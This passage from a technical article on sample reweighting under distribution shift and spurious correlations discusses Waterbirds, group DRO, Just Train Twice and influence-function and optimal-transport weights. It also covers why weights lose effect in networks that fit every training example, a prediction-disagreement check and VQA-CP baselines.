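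| Group | Images | Weight from $p(y)p(s)/p(y,s)$ | Share after weighting | Weight for equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 57% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 20% | 6.51 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 17% | 21.41 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 6% | 1.13 |

With the first formula, 77% of the weighted images still show landbirds, as in the source, and 74% of each type of bird are on land. The effective sample size is about 1,190 out of 4,795. Weighting the groups equally makes sense if worst-group accuracy is the goal, but it reduces the effective sample size to about 650 and puts a quarter of the total weight on 56 photographs.

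In terms of Waterbirds, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that the best possible classifier under the first formula's weighted distribution uses only features of the bird. They assume that bird type and background together produce the picture and are correlated without either causing the other. They also assume that bird type affects the picture only through these features, that the features can be fully recovered from the picture, and that the overlap condition holds. The rest of the picture doesn't help because it comes from the background and chance, and neither is related to bird type after weighting.

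This classifier also has the same expected loss however often each type of bird appears on each background, and no other classifier with that property has a lower loss. The result holds only if the proportion of waterbirds and the look of the birds and backgrounds stay the same, so it does not cover a move to snowy backgrounds.

The assumption about recovering the bird features is easy to violate. If reeds hide part of a duck, the best classifier may need the background to judge how far to trust the visible shape, and its accuracy will then vary with the background. The proof also describes the best possible classifier and not a trained one. A large network that fits every training example may hardly respond to the weights, and even when weighting works, Makar and colleagues warn that it leads to high variance. They reduce the variance with a penalty that pushes the network's features towards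 the same distribution on both backgrounds. They show that the penalty needs the weights too, because without them it biases the model. (If waterbirds are mostly on water, forcing the features to look alike on land and water also removes information about the bird.)

Counting groups works for two backgrounds but not for a spurious feature with thousands of possible values. Writing the formula as $p(y)/p(y \mid s)$ helps here, because a model that predicts the label from the spurious feature can estimate the denominator. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) deals with such features, including in chest X-rays. Its method estimates a distribution in which the feature and the label are unrelated, trains the predictor on it, and chooses between candidate predictors on held-out data from the same distribution. The last step matters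 for any correlation-breaking scheme, because ordinary held-out data would favour the wrong model. In the cow example, the background classifier would score 95% on such data and the shape classifier 80%.

### Balancing groups and group DRO

Instead of weighting the loss, a user can equalise the groups by sampling, either drawing from each group equally often, which repeats the rare images many times, or discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Holstege and colleagues cite Idrissi and colleagues (2022) as finding that such simple balancing is a strong baseline. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing from each group equally often raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to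 87.6%, without any special training algorithm.

Balancing fixes the weights before training, although some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, adjusts the weights as it goes. Its goal is to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It starts with equal group weights $v_g$ and repeats the following steps on each batch. It computes the average loss $L_g$ for each group, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

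$$v_g \leftarrow \frac{v_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} v_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Then it updates the model to reduce $\sum_g v_g L_g$. Here $\eta$ is a step size. If four groups start at 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2, one update with $\eta = 1$ changes the weights to 0.13, 0.19, 0.53 and 0.14. A real run would use a much smaller step, so a group gains a large weight only if its loss stays high over many batches.

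Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in the same comparison, about four points more than balanced sampling. But it gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause. If a group's loss is high because many of its labels are wrong, the algorithm will keep increasing the weight on those mislabeled examples.

### Finding the misleading examples without group labels

All these correlation-breaking methods require the spurious feature's value for every training image. When the group labels are missing, a bias-only model can help identify which examples to upweight. The spurious feature misleads on the examples this model gets wrong, so they should get more weight.

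Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary network without weights, stops early, and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the full dataset with extra weight on those examples. The method relies on the first network learning the spurious feature before the core one. It still needs some group labels in a validation set to choose settings such as the stopping time and the size of the extra weight.

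In the cow example, suppose the first network always follows the background, so its errors are the 5% of photographs where the background disagrees with the label. Multiplying the weight of those photographs by 19 lowers the agreement between background and label to 50% of the weighted data, which breaks the correlation, while multiplying it by 361 lowers the agreement to 5%, which reverses the correlation. The best classifier follows the shape for any factor between 4.75 and 76. Although this range is wide, someone who picks the factor by the classifier's score on a target where the correlation is reversed could easily end up outside it.

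Wrong labels cause a more serious problem, because the first network's predictions disagree with them too. If a random 10% of the labels in the cow example are flipped, the background disagrees with the recorded label in 14% of photographs. In 9.5 of those 14 percentage points, only the label is wrong. Over two thirds of the examples that get extra weight would therefore train the second network on wrong labels.

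Sometimes the type of input suggests a bias-only model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied multimodal reward models, which score a language model's answers to questions about images. Developers train them on pairs of answers with a label for the better one. When the test data came from the training distribution, models trained and tested without the images were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than models that used them, because the text alone often revealed which answer was better. In one dataset, the developers had made the worse answers by inserting false details, so models learned to give lower scores to answers with irrelevant description.

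Their fix is to train a text-only copy alongside the full model and give each pair the weight

$$w_i = \frac{L_i^{\text{text}}}{L_i^{\text{full}} + L_i^{\text{text}}}$$

where $L_i^{\text{text}}$ and $L_i^{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.9 and the full model 0.1, the weight is 0.9, and if the losses are the other way round it is 0.1. A mislabelled pair on which both losses are high gets a weight of around 0.5, so the formula doesn't single out wrong labels as strongly as Just Train Twice does.

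Li and colleagues trained on each of three datasets and tested on the other two. Average accuracy over these six tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training distributions fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This pattern would be expected if the weights had reduced the model's reliance on text shortcuts. However, the scheme treats everything that the text alone can predict as a possible shortcut, even though some of it is legitimate, since an incoherent answer is bad whatever the image shows.

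### Learning the weights from a small labelled set

When a small set of examples has group labels, an algorithm can learn a separate weight for every training example. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network on the weighted data, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of failure on validation data, such as the worst group's loss. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the final network would require retracing the whole training run, so the paper's method, MAPLE, uses only the last step.

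Qiao and colleagues replace this shortcut with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. The effect of example $i$ on the loss over the group-labelled set is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{labelled}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, the example helps and its weight goes up. The calculation is exact only for strictly convex losses, so their method, GSR, trains most of the network without weights and retrains only the last layer with them. To favour struggling groups, it combines the influence scores with the same multiplicative update that group DRO uses.

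The comparison by Qiao and colleagues covers two language tasks as well as Waterbirds and CelebA. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, it has to detect toxic comments, with groups based on the identities that they mention. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
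|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | No | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Balanced sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| MAPLE | No | 91.7% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| GSR | No | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

All the weighting methods beat unweighted training on all four datasets. On Waterbirds and CelebA, even the smallest gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst weighting methods. The choice of method matters more on MultiNLI, where balanced sampling gains only 3.7 points and GSR gains 12.6. The methods' ranking changes between datasets, and differences of a point or two may come from the training setup. GSR averages 82.5%, against 82.0% for group DRO, which needs many more group labels. Without the second-derivative matrix, GSR's average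 falls to 79.4%. GSR's best models didn't give the groups equal total weight, which agrees with Holstege and colleagues' argument against fixed formulas.

Learned weights can overfit the small labelled set, so Qiao and colleagues use half of their group-labelled data to learn the weights and the other half to choose the model. They also report that GSR lowers average accuracy, as methods for group robustness often do.

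GSR was robust to wrong labels in the data it weights. Flipping up to 40% of them barely affected its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because the mislabelled minority images got weights close to zero. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this problem. It builds a reference set from validation images in the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. For each class, it then matches the training examples to the reference examples in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. This also gives each training example a number $f_i$, which indicates how much the total would rise if that example counted for more. The weights are proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, so examples close to the reference set get the most weight,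 and a smaller $\tau$ makes the differences sharper. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is far from the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

On Waterbirds, the average weights were 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Weighting reduced the share of the total weight on images with the matching background from 95% to about 64%, which weakened the correlation but didn't remove it. Worst-group accuracy was nevertheless 90.9%. Flipping 30% of the training labels at random lowered it to 85.3%, but lowered group DRO's from 90.6% to 52.2%.

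Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the two minority groups. This is a harsher test, because a waterbird on land with a flipped label looks like a landbird on land. At a 60% flip rate, 98% of the training images appear to fit the correlation. Their method scored 78.3%, against 7.5% for an earlier method that corrects labels by looking at similar images. The comparison favours methods that have another source of reliable information, and theirs assumes one: a validation set with correct labels and examples from the minority groups.

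The table below lists what each scheme needs and where it is likely to go wrong.

| Scheme | Labels it needs | Shift it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-or-target classifier | None from the target | Covariate shift | Misses changes in the label relation; a few huge weights when overlap is poor |
| Dynamic importance weighting | Class labels for a small target sample, unless the shift is only in the inputs | Any shift with overlap | Noisy weights from small batches; can reward a correlation specific to the target |
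| Entropic projection | None from the target | Changes that the chosen statistics capture | Misses other changes; little gain for flexible models under covariate shift |
| $p(y)p(s)/p(y,s)$ | Spurious feature for all training examples | Changed correlation with that feature | High variance; no protection against other features |
| Balanced groups | Group labels for all training examples | Changed group proportions | Relies on very few images from the smallest group |
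| Group DRO | Group labels for all training examples | Changed group proportions | Puts more weight on groups with wrong labels |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation | Changed correlation that a first network learns early | Puts more weight on wrong labels; too much weight reverses the correlation |
| Shortcut-failure weights | No group labels, but a known type of shortcut | Text cues that stop working | Also discounts legitimate text cues |
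| Influence-function weights | Group labels for a small set | Changed group proportions | Overfits the small set; can't repair features that the network never learned |
| Optimal-transport weights | Correct class and group labels for a small set | Changed group proportions, with wrong training labels | Has no reference for groups missing from the small set |

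## Checking that the weights changed the model

A network trained with sample weights can make almost the same predictions as one trained without them. If the two score differently on the target, the weights are probably not the reason. The difference could come from the random seed, the stopping point or the amount of regularisation (any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). It makes sense to check whether the weights changed the model before drawing conclusions from a target score.

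Sample weights may not have changed the model if the network fits every training example. The training loss is then zero for any choice of weights. Many networks fit the data this well, and the weights can only affect which one training finds.

### How long training can undo the weights

Suppose the training set consists of a cat at $x=-1$ and a dog at $x=1$. The classifier computes a score $ax+b$ and predicts "dog" if the score is positive. An example's margin $m$ is the score for a dog and minus the score for a cat, so a larger margin means a more confident correct answer. The loss is $e^{-m}$, which is close to the usual logistic loss once the margin is large. Now give the dog a weight of 256:

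$$256\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log 256)} \approx e^{-(m-5.55)}$$

The weight has the same effect as subtracting 5.55 from the dog's margin. Gradient descent compensates by giving the dog a margin about 5.55 larger than the cat's, so $b$ levels off at about 2.77. But $a$ keeps growing, because larger margins always reduce the loss. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" is at $-b/a$. It starts at about −0.99, right next to the cat, but is at −0.54 when $a$ reaches 5 and at −0.14 when $a$ reaches 20. It approaches 0, where it would have been without weights, but slowly, because $a$ grows only with the logarithm of the training time.

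The same thing happens with any linear classifier trained with logistic loss if a straight boundary can separate the classes. Training converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weights don't affect this boundary. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

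### Cats against dogs

Byrd and Lipton found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images of each animal. For each of 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, they trained the network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with nine random seeds. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but the effect faded, and by the end there was no clear relation between the two.

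They also measured agreement on individual images. For each weighting, they took a majority vote of the models trained from nine seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 voted models agreed on the label of a test image, while 78% of the single models agreed when only the seed differed. These figures don't show that changing the weights mattered less than changing the seed, because the first compares majority votes and the second compares single models. A majority vote averages out much of the randomness between seeds, so voted models should agree more than single ones even if the weights have some effect. The right comparison for the 82% would be agreement between votes from separate sets of nine seeds with the same weights, which would probably be higher than 78%. The fading effect on the number of predicted dogs is better evidence than these agreement rates.

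Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class to test whether the weights had no effect only because cats and dogs are easy to label. With easy labels, a flexible model can learn the true relation, and Shimodaira's result already implies that weights gain nothing in that case. The network could still fit all the training labels after the flips, and the weights still had no meaningful effect.

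The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. BERT, a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed over 100 epochs on a paraphrase-detection task before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. The weights may well still influence a model fine-tuned for the usual number of epochs.

An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, preserved part of the sample weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but not when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could only speculate about why.

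*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated parts of this work on a smaller scale, with seven weightings, three seeds and 500 epochs. The weights' effect on how the model classified cats and dogs was gone by about epoch 230. Vo also trained models on points in two crescents that no straight line can separate. At the end of training, the weights still affected logistic regression, which can't fit such data perfectly, but not a small neural network that can.

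Vo's test of covariate shift can't show whether weighting helps, because none of the models learned anything useful. The task was to distinguish animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks), and the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, differed between training and testing. The weighted model, the unweighted model and a model trained without any shift all scored about 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Vo blames the variety within each class, but telling animals from vehicles is normally easier than telling cats from dogs, so something else may have gone wrong with the training.

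### Why the weights can drop out entirely

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for some models the weights have no effect on the final result. Their proof covers weights that change during training as well as fixed ones, so it applies to group DRO too. The simplest case is a linear model $f(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters as follows, where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size:

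$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The argument has four steps:

1. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change the multiples, but they can't move the parameters in any other direction.
2. The total change since the start of training is therefore also a sum of multiples of the inputs. If the $n$ inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), these sums form an $n$-dimensional space.
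3. Fitting all $n$ examples exactly means satisfying $n$ linear equations. Exactly one point in the $n$-dimensional space does so.
4. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that point, whatever the weights.

For example, many parameter vectors fit the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ with target values 1 and −1, including $(1,-1,0)$ and $(2,0,-1)$. Of these, only $(1,-1,0)$ is a sum of multiples of the inputs (the first minus the second), so training that starts from zero ends there. If the first example has 100 times the weight of the second, training fits it sooner but still ends at $(1,-1,0)$. Zhai and colleagues confirmed the result on six images of handwritten digits, where unweighted training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

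The weights have to stay above zero, because a weight of zero removes one of the inputs and one of the equations, which can change the solution. So in this setting, discarding examples can produce a solution that no positive weights can.

The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With squared loss, if the weighted and unweighted networks start from the same parameters and train for long enough, the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero as the networks get wider. With logistic loss and no regularisation, the proof works only for linear models, because a network's parameters would grow without limit and the linear approximation would no longer hold.

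An L2 penalty can make the weights matter, but only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the penalised, weighted network still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from the plain unweighted network's by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left all three methods at the same solution. A penalty of 10 prevented them from fitting the data, and they reached different solutions.

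When a weighted model has almost no training loss, the theorem gives a reason to suspect that the sample weights had no effect. It doesn't prove this, because real networks are narrower than the theorem requires and often stop training early.

### When the weights can go anywhere

A different problem affects even small models that can't fit all their data. Some methods choose weights adversarially, minimising the loss on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the source. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied the case where this distance is an f-divergence, the source average of $f(r)$, where $r$ is the weight on an example and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. A limit $\delta$ on the divergence determines how uneven the weights can be.

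Error rates use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst distribution puts as much weight as possible on the wrong answers. These all cost the same, so nothing is gained by giving some of them more weight than others, and because $f$ is convex, equal weights use up the least divergence. Two weights are therefore enough, $r_1$ for all the wrong answers and $r_0$ for all the right ones. If the classifier's error on the source is $e$, its worst-case error is

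$$\max_{r_0,\,r_1 \ge 0}\; e\,r_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-e)f(r_0) + e f(r_1) \le \delta,\quad (1-e)r_0 + e r_1 = 1$$

Here, only $e$ depends on the classifier. Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error rises with $e$ until it reaches 100%. Below 100%, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error on the source.

In the cow and camel example, this means that the background classifier wins. With $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ and $\delta = 1$, the worst-case error works out as $e + \sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for both classifiers:

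| Classifier | Error on the source | Worst case, any weights | Worst case, one weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Shape | 20% | 60% | 20% |

In the last column, there are only two weights, one for photographs where the background agrees with the label and one for those where it doesn't. This restriction doesn't change the background classifier's worst-case error, because it misclassifies exactly the photographs in the second group. But the shape classifier is wrong on 20% of each group, so changing their proportions can't raise its error, and its worst-case error is now lower than the background classifier's.

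Hu and colleagues propose this kind of restriction. The user divides the data into groups and assumes that only the groups' shares will change, not the distribution within each group. The worst-case error then depends on how the errors are spread across the groups as well as how many there are. Group DRO already includes such a restriction, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but the argument about fitting every example does.

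The equivalence isn't exact during training, which uses a smooth loss such as the logistic loss instead of the 0-1 loss. Hu and colleagues show that with a smooth loss, unrestricted adversarial training amounts to unweighted training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The exact result still matters for choosing settings, because picking a penalty by its worst-case error rate over such a set leads to the same choice as picking it by the ordinary error rate.

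In 12 comparisons of linear models, the frequencies of classes or of subcategories could change. Models with one weight per group had the lowest worst-case error in 11 comparisons and were within 0.1 points of the lowest in the other. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error under changes in class frequency was 36.6% without weights, 34.7% with unrestricted adversarial weights and 22.5% with one weight per class. Using one weight per class also raised the error on the source from 14.3% without weights to 19.3%.

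### Regularisation, smaller models and subsampling

If weights stop mattering when a model fits everything, one remedy is to prevent it from doing so. Sagawa and colleagues tested this when they introduced group DRO. They trained models with the usual regularisation, with a much stronger L2 penalty (10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA), and with early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

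| Dataset | Training | Usual regularisation | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unweighted | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Unweighted | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Unweighted | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

With the usual regularisation, all the models fit their training data almost perfectly, and group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. A strong regularisation penalty forces the model to get some training examples wrong, and the weights then influence which ones. With this penalty on CelebA, the unweighted model got 40.4% of its worst training group right, while the group DRO model got 93.4%. On MultiNLI, though, a stronger penalty gave results similar to or worse than those with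 no penalty. Early stopping also leaves some training examples wrong, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the training dynamics behind its effect.

Waterbirds is an exception to the general pattern. Group DRO gained 17 points there with the usual regularisation, although both models classified every training image correctly. Some of the gap may be variation between runs, but a perfect fit doesn't prove that the weights had no effect.

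The choice of baseline also matters, because regularisation made the unweighted models worse. On Waterbirds, group DRO with a strong penalty beat the unweighted model with the same penalty by 63.3 points, but the best unweighted model by only 24.6. The first comparison is the right one for checking whether the weights had an effect, and the second for deciding whether the whole procedure is worth using.

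Smaller models also respond more to weights. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, with weights that gave each group equal influence. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group but had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test accuracies below 40%, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on features from a fixed network. The best small model reached a worst-group test accuracy of 73.4%, while the best model that fit all the training data reached 57.6%.

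They explain this by large models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. In the cow example, a model that follows the background has to memorise the 5% of photographs where the background is misleading. A model that follows the shape has to memorise the 20% where the shape is misleading, so following the background takes less memorising. Giving some photographs more weight doesn't change these percentages. But after discarding photographs until the background agrees with the label only half the time, a model that follows the background has to memorise 50% of those left, compared with 20% for one that follows the shape.

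For large networks, discarding samples worked much better than weighting them. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy. The small weighted network that used all the data had 74.4% worst-group accuracy and 88.7% average accuracy. Byrd and Lipton saw a similar contrast with cats and dogs. Removing training images of one class changed how often the network predicted each animal, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

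Another option is to apply the weights only when retraining the last layer, as GSR does. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the full model, so it is less likely to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights when the last layer can't fit every example.

### A loss that keeps responding to weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the real culprit is the loss function and not the size of the model. In the example with one cat and one dog, the weight stopped mattering because it only shifted the dog's margin by a constant while both margins kept growing. They propose a loss that falls more slowly once the margin passes a threshold $\beta$:

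$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m - (\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

For large margins, a weight of $w$ now has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and this effect doesn't become negligible as margins grow. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 256, the dog's margin ends up $256^{1/3} \approx 6.3$ times as large as the cat's, and the boundary converges to −0.73 as training continues. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the limit under this loss depends on the weights.

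The usual importance weights may be too small. In one theoretical analysis, one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, and the target is balanced. The importance weight for the rarer class is $\tau$ times that of the other, but in the proof a weight of about $\tau^3$ balances the two classes' influence on training. With that weight, under suitable conditions, the error goes to zero as the data grow, while the max-margin classifier's error can remain at least 1/8.

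They then trained networks without regularisation, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%, with ten seeds per setting. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats, and the other used a 2% sample of CelebA. With weights, the new loss did significantly better than cross-entropy (the usual loss) on both tasks. Raising the weights to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA improved the new loss's results further, but made little difference to cross-entropy. Early stopping helped both losses, and the new one was still significantly better on cats and dogs.

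In the cow example, squaring the weights that break the correlation gives the weights that reverse it. Higher powers compensate for the weak response to weighting of a network that fits every training sample, so combining them with early stopping or a small model could easily overcorrect.

### Comparing predictions

A practical check is whether a weighted and an unweighted model disagree on more examples than two models that differ only in their random seed. The check compares predictions instead of accuracy because two models can be equally accurate but wrong on different examples. It also works on unlabelled target inputs.

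The user trains several models with weights and several without, giving each its own seed and keeping everything else the same. Let $D_{uw}$ be the average share of inputs on which an unweighted and a weighted model give different labels. $D_{uu}$ is the same average for pairs of unweighted models, and $D_{ww}$ for pairs of weighted ones. The disagreement due to the weights is then

$$\Delta = D_{uw} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{uu} + D_{ww}\right)$$

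Suppose that pairs of unweighted models disagree on 12% of inputs and pairs of weighted models on 14%. If mixed pairs disagree on 13%, $\Delta$ is zero and we have no evidence that the weights changed the model. If mixed pairs disagree on 21%, $\Delta$ is 8 points, as it would be if the weights reliably flipped the prediction on 8% of inputs.

With two classes, $\Delta$ estimates the average of $(\pi_u(x) - \pi_w(x))^2$, where $\pi_u(x)$ and $\pi_w(x)$ are the probabilities, over random seeds, that an unweighted and a weighted model label input $x$ as a dog. Squaring the difference makes small effects hard to see, because weights that raise this probability by 10 percentage points on every input give a $\Delta$ of only 1 percentage point.

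Chance can also produce a positive $\Delta$. With five models of each kind, there are 126 ways to divide the ten into two sets of five. If the weights had no effect, the true division would give the largest $\Delta$ about 0.8% of the time.

If group labels are available, it is better to calculate $\Delta$ for each group, because a change confined to a small group, such as waterbirds on land, hardly affects the overall figure.

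The weighted and unweighted models should be compared at several settings, because the effect of the weights depends on training time and regularisation. Useful points to test are the usual stopping epoch, the epoch at which training accuracy reaches 100%, and one much later, each with weak, usual and strong penalties. Both models in a comparison should have the same epoch and penalty, or $\Delta$ will include the effects of those differences. If $\Delta$ is large early on and then fades, any gain depends on when training stops, so the description of the method should include the stopping rule. If $\Delta$ is close to zero at the settings that produced the higher target score, the gain more likely came from a lucky seed or from more careful tuning of the weighted model.

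Even a clearly positive $\Delta$ can have little to do with which examples got the extra weight, because uneven weights make training noisier. On Waterbirds, for example, weighting the groups equally greatly reduces the effective sample size, and would do so whichever images carried the large weights. Training a third set of models with the same weights, shuffled at random among the training examples, can control for this. Shuffling keeps the effective sample size the same, but on average it leaves the background as strongly correlated with the label as it was without weighting. If these models do as well on the target as those trained with the real weights, the gain didn't come from weighting the right examples.

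A narrower test is to shuffle the weights only among examples with the same label. On Waterbirds, equal group weights break the correlation between bird type and background, but they also raise the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. Shuffling within each type of bird keeps the 50% share but leaves about 95% of the weighted images on the usual background. If models trained with the shuffled weights do as well as models trained with the real ones, the gain came from rebalancing the labels rather than from breaking the correlation.

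## Reading a rise in target accuracy

Even if the weights have clearly changed the model, a higher target score may mean that the model has learned to use the core feature, or only that it has adjusted to which labels are common in the target. Research on VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images, shows how much a model can gain from that adjustment alone.

### High scores without looking at the image

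In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. Many answers are easy to guess from the first words of the question. For example, "yes" is correct for most questions that ask whether something is in the image. The VQA-CP dataset (for "changing priors") was designed to make such guesses fail. It groups the questions of an earlier dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first words, then splits them between training and test sets by type and answer, so that the answer frequencies for each type are roughly inverted. If "no" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "yes" tends to be the usual answer in the test. Question type is therefore a spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses in the target.

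Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, built several deliberately useless models to show how little a high score on this target can mean. They scored each model on the target and on 8,000 training questions that they had held back, which follow the source distribution:

| Model | Source, all | Source, yes/no | Target, all | Target, yes/no | Target, number | Target, other |
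|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62% | 70.10% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35% | 55.36% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| Standard network | 64.73% | 79.45% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Standard network, top answer masked | 30.90% | 44.12% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| Random-image regulariser | 54.24% | 64.22% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

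The first two models do not use the image. The first picks answers at random, in proportion to how often each answer appears with that type of question in training. The second uses the inverse of those frequencies, so it more often picks answers that were rare in training. The second model beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions in the target, but it scores about 15 points lower than the first on yes/no questions from the source.

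The masked model is the standard network with its first choice blocked, so that it always gives its second choice. This nearly doubles its accuracy on yes/no questions in the target, but halves its overall accuracy on the source. (On yes/no questions, the scores for the first and second choices add up to more than 100%. VQA's standard scoring rule gives full credit for any answer that at least three of ten annotators gave, so "yes" and "no" can both count as correct.)

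The random-image regulariser is closer to methods that researchers have seriously proposed. During training, it also pairs each question with a random image and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high probability. This is meant to discourage answers that the image doesn't support. But the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of the usual answer raises the probability of others. With a heavy penalty, the network favours answers that were rare in training. Its target accuracy rises by 16.5 points, while its source accuracy falls by 10.5.

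Researchers usually check source performance by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there, which hides most of this loss. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and the regulariser has little imbalance to reverse. The retrained copy scored 57.24%, only 2.7 points below the standard network.

### What these baselines show about reweighting

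These models show that reversing the answer frequencies raises accuracy on VQA-CP, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on question type. None of them was trained with reweighting, so they don't show that reweighting fails on VQA-CP, or that any particular reweighted model has reversed the frequencies. But accurate importance weights for the test set would encourage the same reversal, as they did for the classifier that learned to label everything on grass a camel.

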